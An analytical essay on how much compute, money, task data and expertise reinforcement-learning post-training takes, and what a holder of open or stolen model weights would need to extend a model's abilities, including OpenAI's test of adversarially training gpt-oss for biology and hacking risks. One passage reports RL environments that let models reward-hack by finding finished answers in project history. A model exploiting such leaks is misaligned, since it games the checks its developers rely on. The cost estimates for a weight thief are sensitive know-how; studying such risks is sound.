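In his November 2026 lecture, Lambert showed a SemiAnalysis chart under the heading that post-training now takes most of a frontier laboratory's compute. The chart divides the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI by type of work, from the first quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2026.

| Use of compute | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
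|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training and RL | 5% | 55% |
| Everything else (the remainder) | 28% | 38% |

Taken at face value, the chart shows post-training going from about a thirteenth of pretraining's compute to nearly eight times as much. The chart is an outside estimate. Its later quarters are estimated, and the last is partly a forecast because it still had six weeks to run when Lambert spoke. Lambert credits the chart to SemiAnalysis, via the news site OfficeChai. His slide does not explain how the firm divided the compute, so it is unclear, for example, where SemiAnalysis counts an experiment that tests a new pretraining recipe and then applies RL to the result.

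SemiAnalysis's own earlier article provides a rough check. In that article, from June 2025, SemiAnalysis described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. If the ratio of post-training to pretraining had risen steadily from one-thirteenth to eight, it would have reached about 0.7 by then. Either most of the shift came after mid-2025, or the chart counts much more than the RL spending described in the article, or both.

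The companies may have increased their pretraining compute even as its share of the total fell. If their total compute grew about fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did, it rose about 45-fold over the period. Pretraining compute would then have grown nearly fivefold, despite its share falling from 67% to 7%, and post-training compute about 500-fold.

Growth like that cannot continue for long. Once post-training takes 55% of all compute, giving it the rest would increase its compute only 1.8 times. If the estimate is roughly right, RL compute at these two companies must soon grow at about the pace of their total compute, as Epoch forecast. They could keep up the faster growth a little longer by moving chips away from serving customers. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis discussed such a shift over the next few years in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026).

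### A company's share and a single run

The chart covers everything the two companies did, including experiments, failed runs, and models they never released, so it doesn't show that a frontier model's RL now takes eight times as much compute as its pretraining.

The best evidence on how much R&D compute spending goes into released models comes from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They estimated the FLOP used to train each released model, converted it to dollars under a range of assumptions about chip efficiency and prices, and compared the results with what each company spent on R&D compute. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose that spending when they listed their shares.

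| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The final runs include both pretraining and post-training. MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40% of its final-run spending went on one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could place only between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12%. The $534,700 that MiniMax advertised for the RL of its M1 model was about 0.4% of its R&D compute spending for the year.

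These are shares of spending, and final runs would account for a larger share of the FLOP because experiments waste more chip time. The OpenAI figure dates from 2024, before RL took up much of any laboratory's budget, and RL may need more or fewer experiments per final run than pretraining did.

If Anthropic and OpenAI put 62% of their compute into training of all kinds in late 2026, as the SemiAnalysis chart implies, and a tenth of that went to final runs, those runs would take about 6% of the companies' compute. The split of that 6% between pretraining and RL depends on how much experimentation each stage needs. If half of the pretraining compute and a twentieth of the RL compute went to final runs, the final RL runs would use slightly less compute than the final pretraining runs, even though the total RL budget would be eight times the pretraining budget.

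Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If 55% of that went to post-training, that would be about $5.5 billion, enough for about 27 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at $200 million each. Most of the Claude models released that year took less compute than one such run. Even allowing for poor chip efficiency in RL, most of the money must have gone to something other than those models' final runs. Some of it probably paid for models that Anthropic hasn't released.

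The difference between the two kinds of figure matters to someone who holds a model's weights, because the company's share includes the cost of finding out which tasks, rewards and settings work. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns this from the frontier could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. Companies further behind should therefore spend less on experiments and a larger share on final runs. In their data, MiniMax's share fits that expectation and Z.ai's does not, but they consider three companies too few to settle the question.

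### When pretraining gets cheaper

For the same amount of RL, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute also rises when pretraining takes less compute. The most extreme example is in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) by Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Magic reports that it matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP, for about $0.5 million. A second run cost about $4 million and predicted held-out text better than every open base model that Magic tested. Magic estimates that reaching that level with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million.

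Magic measured how well each model predicted text that it had kept out of training, including private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to private mathematics problems. Its advantage over DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about 48-fold on code, 45-fold on papers and 127-fold on mathematics. Its advantage over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on mathematics was only 15-fold. Magic chose the tests and had focused on programming and AI research at the expense of subjects such as local news, so the gain for a general model is probably smaller. It removed documents that overlapped with its training data and asked Fireworks AI, a hosting company, to check the rival models' scores.

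The hypothetical RL run of one million rollouts, each a million tokens long, takes about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, excluding the compute for generating the rollouts. That is about 2% of V4-Pro's pretraining compute, but about the same as the compute needed to pretrain an equally good base model with Magic's recipe. Starting from existing weights would save 98% of the total compute in the first case and half in the second, although the RL run takes the same compute in both.

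Magic's figures cover only its final runs. The company improved its recipe through tens of changes over what it calls "a while", and it doesn't report the compute used for that work. A good prediction score is also only a proxy for what the model can do after RL, though pretraining loss was an excellent guide to performance after RL in the chess experiments.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own private code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. METR, the evaluation group that published the analysis, gave a plausible range of four to ten times, according to Radar Digital. Measures of the finished models' abilities had not accelerated to match.

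The curve alone doesn't show whether OpenAI spent more compute on pretraining or used it better. More pretraining compute lowers RL's relative share, while a more efficient recipe for the same quality of model raises it. SemiAnalysis had reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems after 18 months on one base model, which would fit either explanation.

Limits on pretraining could also raise the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories pace the development of stronger models using limits on pretraining loss and other measurements. According to Lorica, Anthropic objects that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of RL instead.

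### How close RL has come to pretraining scale

The evidence for individual developers, leaving out Cursor and DeepSeek, is as follows.

| Model or company | Kind of evidence | RL or post-training compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3 (2024–25) | Company chart, with an outside reading | Unknown; o3 had ten times o1's RL |
| All developers (January 2025) | Amodei's statement | Small |
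| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Outside estimate | Probably under 5% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Company statement | About equal |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Rough calculations from outside estimates | About 10% to 150% |
| Qwen (January 2026) | Outside estimate | About 5% |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Company statement | Unknown; both together under 10^26 FLOP |
| Anthropic and OpenAI (late 2026) | Outside estimate, partly a forecast | About 8 times, including experiments |

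Evidence supports the claim that developers of some models used at least as much compute for RL as for pretraining the base model. The direct evidence is xAI's and Cursor's own statements, and neither company published the amounts. Not every leading model in 2025 used that much compute for RL, and the figures for Google and Alibaba suggest that a model could be competitive without it.

The claim that the two largest independent laboratories now spend several times as much compute on post-training as on pretraining rests on one estimate with an unknown method. They very probably do spend more on post-training, which is consistent with OpenAI's reliance on one base model for 18 months, Cursor's 85% compute share for added training, and the rapid growth in the length of tasks. The exact shares are much less certain.

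There is no direct evidence for the strongest claim, that a single RL run has matched the largest pretraining runs at 10^26 FLOP or more. Anthropic's disclosure makes this less likely than it seemed when outsiders assumed that every frontier model used several times that much compute. RL seems to have caught up with pretraining partly because developers now get good base models from less pretraining compute, and partly because RL compute has grown greatly since R1.

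## What a weight holder would have to supply

How much a weight holder spends depends mostly on the size of the run, and published figures are good enough to estimate the cost of three sizes. The small run copies DeepSeek-R1. The middle run uses as much compute as the base model's pretraining, which for DeepSeek-V3 was 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The large run uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the limit that Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models.

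### Three bills

Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assume prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For RL, they assume in their main text that chips reach 5–20% of peak speed, and in their appendix 1–10%. The estimates below use 10%, which falls in both ranges, with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and a price of $2 an hour. An H100-hour then yields 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, about a third of the figure assumed for pretraining. Three months is 2,160 hours. The small run needs no conversion, because DeepSeek published its GPU-hours and an H800 has the same peak speed as an H100.

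| Run | GPU-hours | Cost | Chips for three months | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like R1's | 147,000 | $0.3 million | 68 | A research group with a large grant |
| Equal to V3's pretraining | 9 million (5–18 million) | $18 million ($9–37 million) | 4,200 (2,100–8,500) | A well-funded company |
| Leading laboratory | 140 million (70–280 million) | $280 million ($140–560 million) | 64,000 (32,000–129,000) | A government or a very rich company |

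The ranges cover chips running at 20% of peak down to 5%. At 1%, roughly the rate in R1-Zero's training, the middle run would cost about $180 million. At the rate in V3's pretraining, it would cost $5.3 million.

The low cost also depends on the model's size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many active parameters as V3, so the same rollouts would cost about $0.8 million. Smaller models cost much less. OpenRSI, a project that tests AI research agents on real training work, puts one RL run on a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model at 20,864 H100-hours. That is about $42,000, or ten H100s running for three months, which many university groups could afford.

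Some start-ups could afford even the large run. Reflection AI, which develops open models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for Nvidia chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026). Three months of that contract cost $450 million, and the large run would cost a little over 60% of that. A government could also pay, but one that cannot buy advanced chips freely might have trouble getting 64,000 of them.

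### Failed runs and experiments

These prices cover a single successful run. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for between 9.6% and 22.6% of R&D compute spending. If the same shares applied to a weight holder, total R&D compute spending would be $1.3–3.1 million for the small run, $80–190 million for the middle one and $1.2–2.9 billion for the large one.

Those totals are probably too high for someone who follows a published recipe, because the three companies also paid for pretraining research and for models they never released. The low end of the estimate, though, fits the only outside project with a reported total. Prime Intellect had about $1.5 million worth of chips for all its work on INTELLECT-3.

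*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project run by the non-profit Open Athena, made its Snowball model, which has 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active. The team trained more than 100 post-trained versions. Only 14 are in the released model's lineage, which combines supervised fine-tuning, RL, preference training and the merging of several models' weights. Most versions did worse than their predecessors on at least some tests, so the team could not simply keep whichever model had improved on all of them.

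### Tasks and graders

A weight holder would also need RL tasks, and no ready-made source of them compares to the web. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, argues that pretraining benefited from luck, because people had already spent decades putting documents online for other reasons. An RL task has to record the setting, the tools and what someone wanted, and people rarely write all of that down when they do a job.

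Software is the main exception, since programmers keep old versions of their code, write tests and record why they made each change. Even so, few changes make usable tasks. SWE-bench started with about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 projects. About one in eight had a linked problem report and a changed test, and only a fifth of those would still run. That left 2,294 tasks, or 2.5% of the original changes. OpenAI later paid 93 developers to review 1,699 of these tasks, and they flagged more than two-thirds for removal. A further audit found that about a sixth of the 500 tasks OpenAI kept were also broken.

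Automation makes up for the low yield. SemiAnalysis describes SWE-rebench, a benchmark built by having a language model write each project's installation instructions and then running the tests to check them. This produced 21,336 tasks from 450,000 changes, a yield of almost 5%. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub to train V3.2.

Outside software, weight holders mostly have to buy tasks or make them. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain collected prices from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports similar prices in China for recorded examples of office work.

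| Item | Typical price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One especially complex software task | $20,000, rarely | Barber and Denain |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Faithful replica of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One recorded task with real user behaviour | 1,000–3,000 yuan ($140–420) | Huxiu |
| One recorded task across several tools | Up to about 10,000 yuan ($1,400) | Huxiu |

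Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, and a buyer who wants sole use pays four to five times as much. At the usual price, a set as large as DeepSeek's 24,667 would cost $5–49 million, at least 16 times the compute cost of a run like R1's. A smaller set can still help. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) says that specialists at the data company Mercor prepared 1,928 tasks to train an open Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. The model's score on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27%. At the usual price, 1,928 tasks would cost $0.4–3.9 million. Mercor sells such tasks, so it had a reason to publish a good result.

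Tasks are a small part of the leading laboratories' costs. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the next year. They compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2026. EconoTimes reports a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, though that covers much more than RL environments. Huxiu puts the whole Chinese budget for advanced training data at only 1–2 billion yuan, or roughly $140–280 million. The Forbes and Huxiu figures probably cover different things.

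How much should one task cost? Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, answer by looking at the compute each task consumes. They assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each and use the retail price of xAI's Grok 4, $15 per million output tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

A developer that uses the task in five runs spends $2,400 on compute for it, so it is not worth saving a few hundred dollars by buying a badly made task. Erdil and colleagues' company, Mechanize, sells RL tasks and so has an interest in this conclusion. The calculation is also different for a weight holder, who pays for chips rather than the retail price. On a model with 32 billion active parameters, the same 32 million tokens take about 8 × 10^18 FLOP including generation, or about $46 at 10% of peak. By Erdil and colleagues' reasoning, the holder of such a model should buy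 more tasks, and cheaper ones, than a leading laboratory does.

Cheap tasks can teach the model to cheat. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the RL environments Xiaomi released with MiMo v2.6 leaked information through the project history, where a model can find the finished answer. Paying more does not always help. Huxiu describes a 5 million yuan order that passed through several subcontractors, leaving the workers who filled it 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the data was careful work and the rest was padding. Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control, more than finding experts, as the main obstacle to making more tasks.

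### Software and staff

Free RL software exists, and several of the outside groups used it. Feuer considers it immature compared with what the leading laboratories have. Marin started from two open packages but still had to build its own system for training and testing. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier often prefer to buy data for supervised fine-tuning, because large RL systems are hard to get working.

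Software quality affects how many chips a run needs. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano calls it a myth that generating rollouts takes far more compute than training on them, and blames poorly optimised open software. If arithmetic were the only constraint, a developer would need one generating chip for every three training chips. Microsoft AI's largest job, which had 768 training chips, would then have needed 1,024 chips in total instead of 4,864. Cassano was describing a limit that no real run reaches, and Cursor had help from Fireworks AI, whose business is fast generation. A weight holder with ordinary software should therefore expect a ratio of generating to training chips closer to Microsoft's, or even higher.

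A weight holder would also need technical knowledge that doesn't appear in a budget, because someone without it can waste a whole run before finding the cause of a failure. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor stored numbers at 4 bits during part of training, and training collapsed after about a hundred RL steps when it used a fast but slightly inexact method of division. Exact division fixed the problem. In a mixture-of-experts model, tiny rounding differences can also send a token to one expert during generation and another during training, so the update changes a part of the network that didn't help produce the answer. To prevent this, Cursor recorded which experts the model used during generation and made the training chips use the same ones.

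This takes skilled people, and the published compute budgets leave out their pay. Ten engineers at an assumed $300,000 a year cost $750,000 for three months. That is more than twice the compute cost of a run like R1's, but only about 4% of the middle bill. For small runs, tasks and people can easily cost more than compute.

### What a stolen model could do for itself

A strong model can do part of this work. Developers already use models to write tasks, build sandboxes for them, grade answers and write training code.

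Ornith (2026) built its Ornith-1.5 models around self-made tasks. The model proposes new tasks, writes the supporting material for each one and attempts them, and RL trains it on the results. The largest version, with 397 billion parameters, scores 86.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 56.0% on DeepSWE, compared with 85.0% and 59.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. A developer can therefore reach a high level with many self-made tasks, but these scores don't measure how much better or worse the model would be with bought ones.

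Developers are also increasingly making their own tasks for work without a clear right answer. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes RL on an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, with synthetic tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations. No program can check a legal chronology or an investment memo, so the company gave each task its own scoring scheme. The model improved on all six office-work benchmarks the company tried, by an average of 4.1 points.

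Using a model instead of specialists to write tasks could save a lot of money. If a model needs 200,000 tokens to draft and check a candidate task, and one candidate in 20 is usable (about the yield of SWE-rebench), each usable task takes 4 million tokens. Those tokens would cost $60 at Grok 4's retail price, and less for a thief running its own copy, compared with $200 to $2,000 for a task written by a specialist.

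But a model that writes and grades its own tasks can miss the same errors at both steps. Its tasks will also tend to resemble what it already knows, while a doctor or an accountant knows which mistakes matter in practice. In January 2026 SemiAnalysis saw much promise in model-written scoring schemes but found that the laboratories still mainly bought data made by people. A thief would have no staff experts in most fields and no customers whose work could suggest realistic tasks.

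A stolen model also cannot yet replace the engineers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives early evidence, from a test called InnovationEval, that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D. The model would make a competent team faster, but a thief without such a team would still struggle to run RL on a model with trillions of parameters.

### Spreading the work over several sites

The chips for an RL run can be spread across several sites. In pretraining, thousands of chips work on the same batch and exchange results constantly, so they need very fast links and usually sit in the same data centre. In RL, each rollout can be generated independently, so a distant site needs only a recent copy of the weights and a list of tasks. It sends back the finished rollouts with some bookkeeping data.

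Cursor trained Composer 2 this way. It used GPUs in three regions and ran the sandboxes on ordinary computers in four. One cluster did all the training, while others in the United States and Europe generated rollouts. Cassano said Cursor did this because very large single clusters are hard to find on the market. Cursor could also borrow the chips that served its previous model, Composer 1.5, when few customers were using it.

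The obstacle is the size of the weights. Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte, and the training cluster produced a new version every 5 to 15 minutes. Sending one copy over a link of 10 gigabits a second would take about 13 minutes, so the next version could be ready before it arrived. Each RL step changes the weights only slightly, so Cursor sent only the differences from the previous version, which compressed to a few gigabytes and would cross the same link in seconds. Each site used them to rebuild an exact copy, usually in under a minute, and stopped generating for about 30 seconds to load it.

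If 84% of the chips generated rollouts, as in Microsoft AI's split, the middle run would need only about 670 of its 4,200 chips in one place, and the large run about 10,000 of its 64,000. Better software for generating rollouts would reduce the number of chips needed elsewhere, which would raise the central cluster's share without making it larger.

Prime Intellect went further in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Volunteers around the world contributed GPUs to generate rollouts, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. Because the company could not trust strangers' machines, its software checked that each contributor had run the correct model. The project showed that the method works across ordinary internet connections, but it did not show large gains. INTELLECT-2 scored only slightly higher than its starting point, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which had already been through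 RL.

INTELLECT-2 was also small enough for the work to be spread across sites. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take 64 gigabytes and fit on a single H100, with little room to spare. Kimi K3's weights take 2.8 terabytes even at 8 bits. They fill 35 H100s, so they need five linked eight-chip machines, before counting the cache for a single rollout. Work on a model this large can therefore be spread only across several substantial data centres, not across sites with one such machine or volunteers' spare GPUs.

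The central cluster has a minimum size too. Ordinary training stores the weights, the change calculated for each weight and two running averages of past changes. At 16 bits each, these take up about 5.4 terabytes for DeepSeek-V3, which would fill 67 H100s. The small run would occupy only 68 chips for three months, so this would leave almost none for generation. A holder would do better to rent more chips for less time, as DeepSeek did with 512, or to train only a small set of added weights. The same calculation for K3 gives about 280 chips.

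### A base model or a finished one

Two people can hold equally well pretrained weights and face very different bills, depending on how much RL the weights have already had.

Cassano describes RL as having two phases. Early on, the model improves very quickly, he thinks because it learns to answer like an expert rather than like any writer on the internet. After that, each improvement takes a lot of compute. Someone who holds a base model can therefore get the early gains with a small run, while someone who holds a finished model starts in the second phase.

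Ord's rule of 15 points per tenfold increase in RL compute gives a rough estimate of the cost. If a developer has already spent 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a model's RL, the middle run would raise the model's score by about 0.4 points for $18 million, and the large run by about 4.5 points for $280 million. The rule may be too pessimistic for a developer that concentrates on one field, since SWE-2 gained about five points over a model that Moonshot had already trained heavily, and Cognition very probably spent far less than $280 million.

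The finished model can also write and grade tasks, which a base model does badly, and it is useful immediately. However, heavy RL has made its attempts more alike, so further training teaches it less. A thief who could choose would therefore take both the base and finished models. Someone who downloads an open model gets only the versions its developer published.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, together with a study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers acted as a capable attacker would. They used further RL on the finished gpt-oss to make it as strong as they could in two dangerous areas, biology and hacking, and compared the result with other models.

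Even after the added training, gpt-oss did not outperform o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, which the company rated below its high-risk threshold in both areas. Compared with other open models, the trained version was at most slightly better in biology and did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the model.

OpenAI has some of the best RL software and staff in the world, so an ordinary weight holder would probably have done worse with gpt-oss. But the company wanted to release the model and judged its own work, and a later attacker may have better methods. The result is also specific to gpt-oss, and open models have improved a great deal since.

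By October 2026, gpt-oss was no longer hard to match. Feuer rates Snowball about level with it. Snowball's average rank across Marin's tests is 8.13 and gpt-oss's is 8.93, where lower is better, but the difference is too small to be reliable. He still places Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open models of similar size. The limit that OpenAI found in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what RL could add to a model like Kimi K3.

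Later work on ordinary tasks has also come closer to closed models than OpenAI did. Paper Instruments reports that Ultramarine came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 on the company's own test of office work and cost $0.13 per task, against $6.96 for Opus. The table shows results from Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), which adapted an open DeepSeek model to separate uses. The closed models' figures are their best scores at any effort setting.

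| Test | Noeri's adapted model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench (finance and law) | 66.0% | 55.4% | 40.2% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations) | 50.4% | 35.8% | 22.0% |
| Harvey LAB (law) | 40.5% | 18.5% | 7.7% |

Both companies sell adapted models and chose which results to publish. Noeri also improved the software around the model and the data, so the gains did not all come from training the weights. The closed models had no such adaptation. The same effort might have closed or reversed the gap, though customers usually cannot retrain a closed model that way.

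### Does a weight holder need to keep up?

Lambert gave the strongest warning about access in his November lecture, where he said that complete post-training at the frontier was quickly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes. He did not say that it was already out of reach for outsiders, and he called the problem solvable with a lot of funding and commitment. He has an interest in that funding because he heads Trillium Labs, a new non-profit for post-training research, but the three bills support his warning. Anyone who wants to match the best general models must pay something like the large bill, with experiments, and buy tasks in every field.

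Lambert (2026) describes efficient specialised models, trained from open weights, as a core product of the open-model economy in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*. Cassano argues for them from a builder's perspective, comparing a model to a storage drive with a limited number of bits. A general model has to use those bits for everything, while Cursor can use them all for software engineering in its own editor. Cursor did this with tens of thousands of GPUs, when the big laboratories had millions. It bought no environments from vendors, because GitHub is full of working code and its own product supplied the rest.

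Marin's experience fits both views. It attempted broad post-training in the open on a non-profit's budget and ended up about a year behind comparable open models. Companies that focused on one kind of work say they matched or beat leading closed models on tests of that work.

A company selling a general assistant has to keep up with its rivals because its customers can switch to a better assistant next month. Other holders may not have to. A law firm needs a model that handles its own documents well, and a government may have stolen a model for one purpose. A rival's newer model does not make theirs worse at those jobs. If Epoch AI is right that RL is becoming more efficient, reaching a given level of skill should also take less compute over time, even as the best models improve.

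This argument is weaker when the model's users compete with people who have better models. A model that finds flaws in software is less useful once defenders have a better one, and a company that writes code with last year's model competes with others that use this year's. The argument is also weaker for tasks lasting many hours, where SWE-2 scored less than half as high as GPT-6 Astra despite scoring close to it on shorter tasks.
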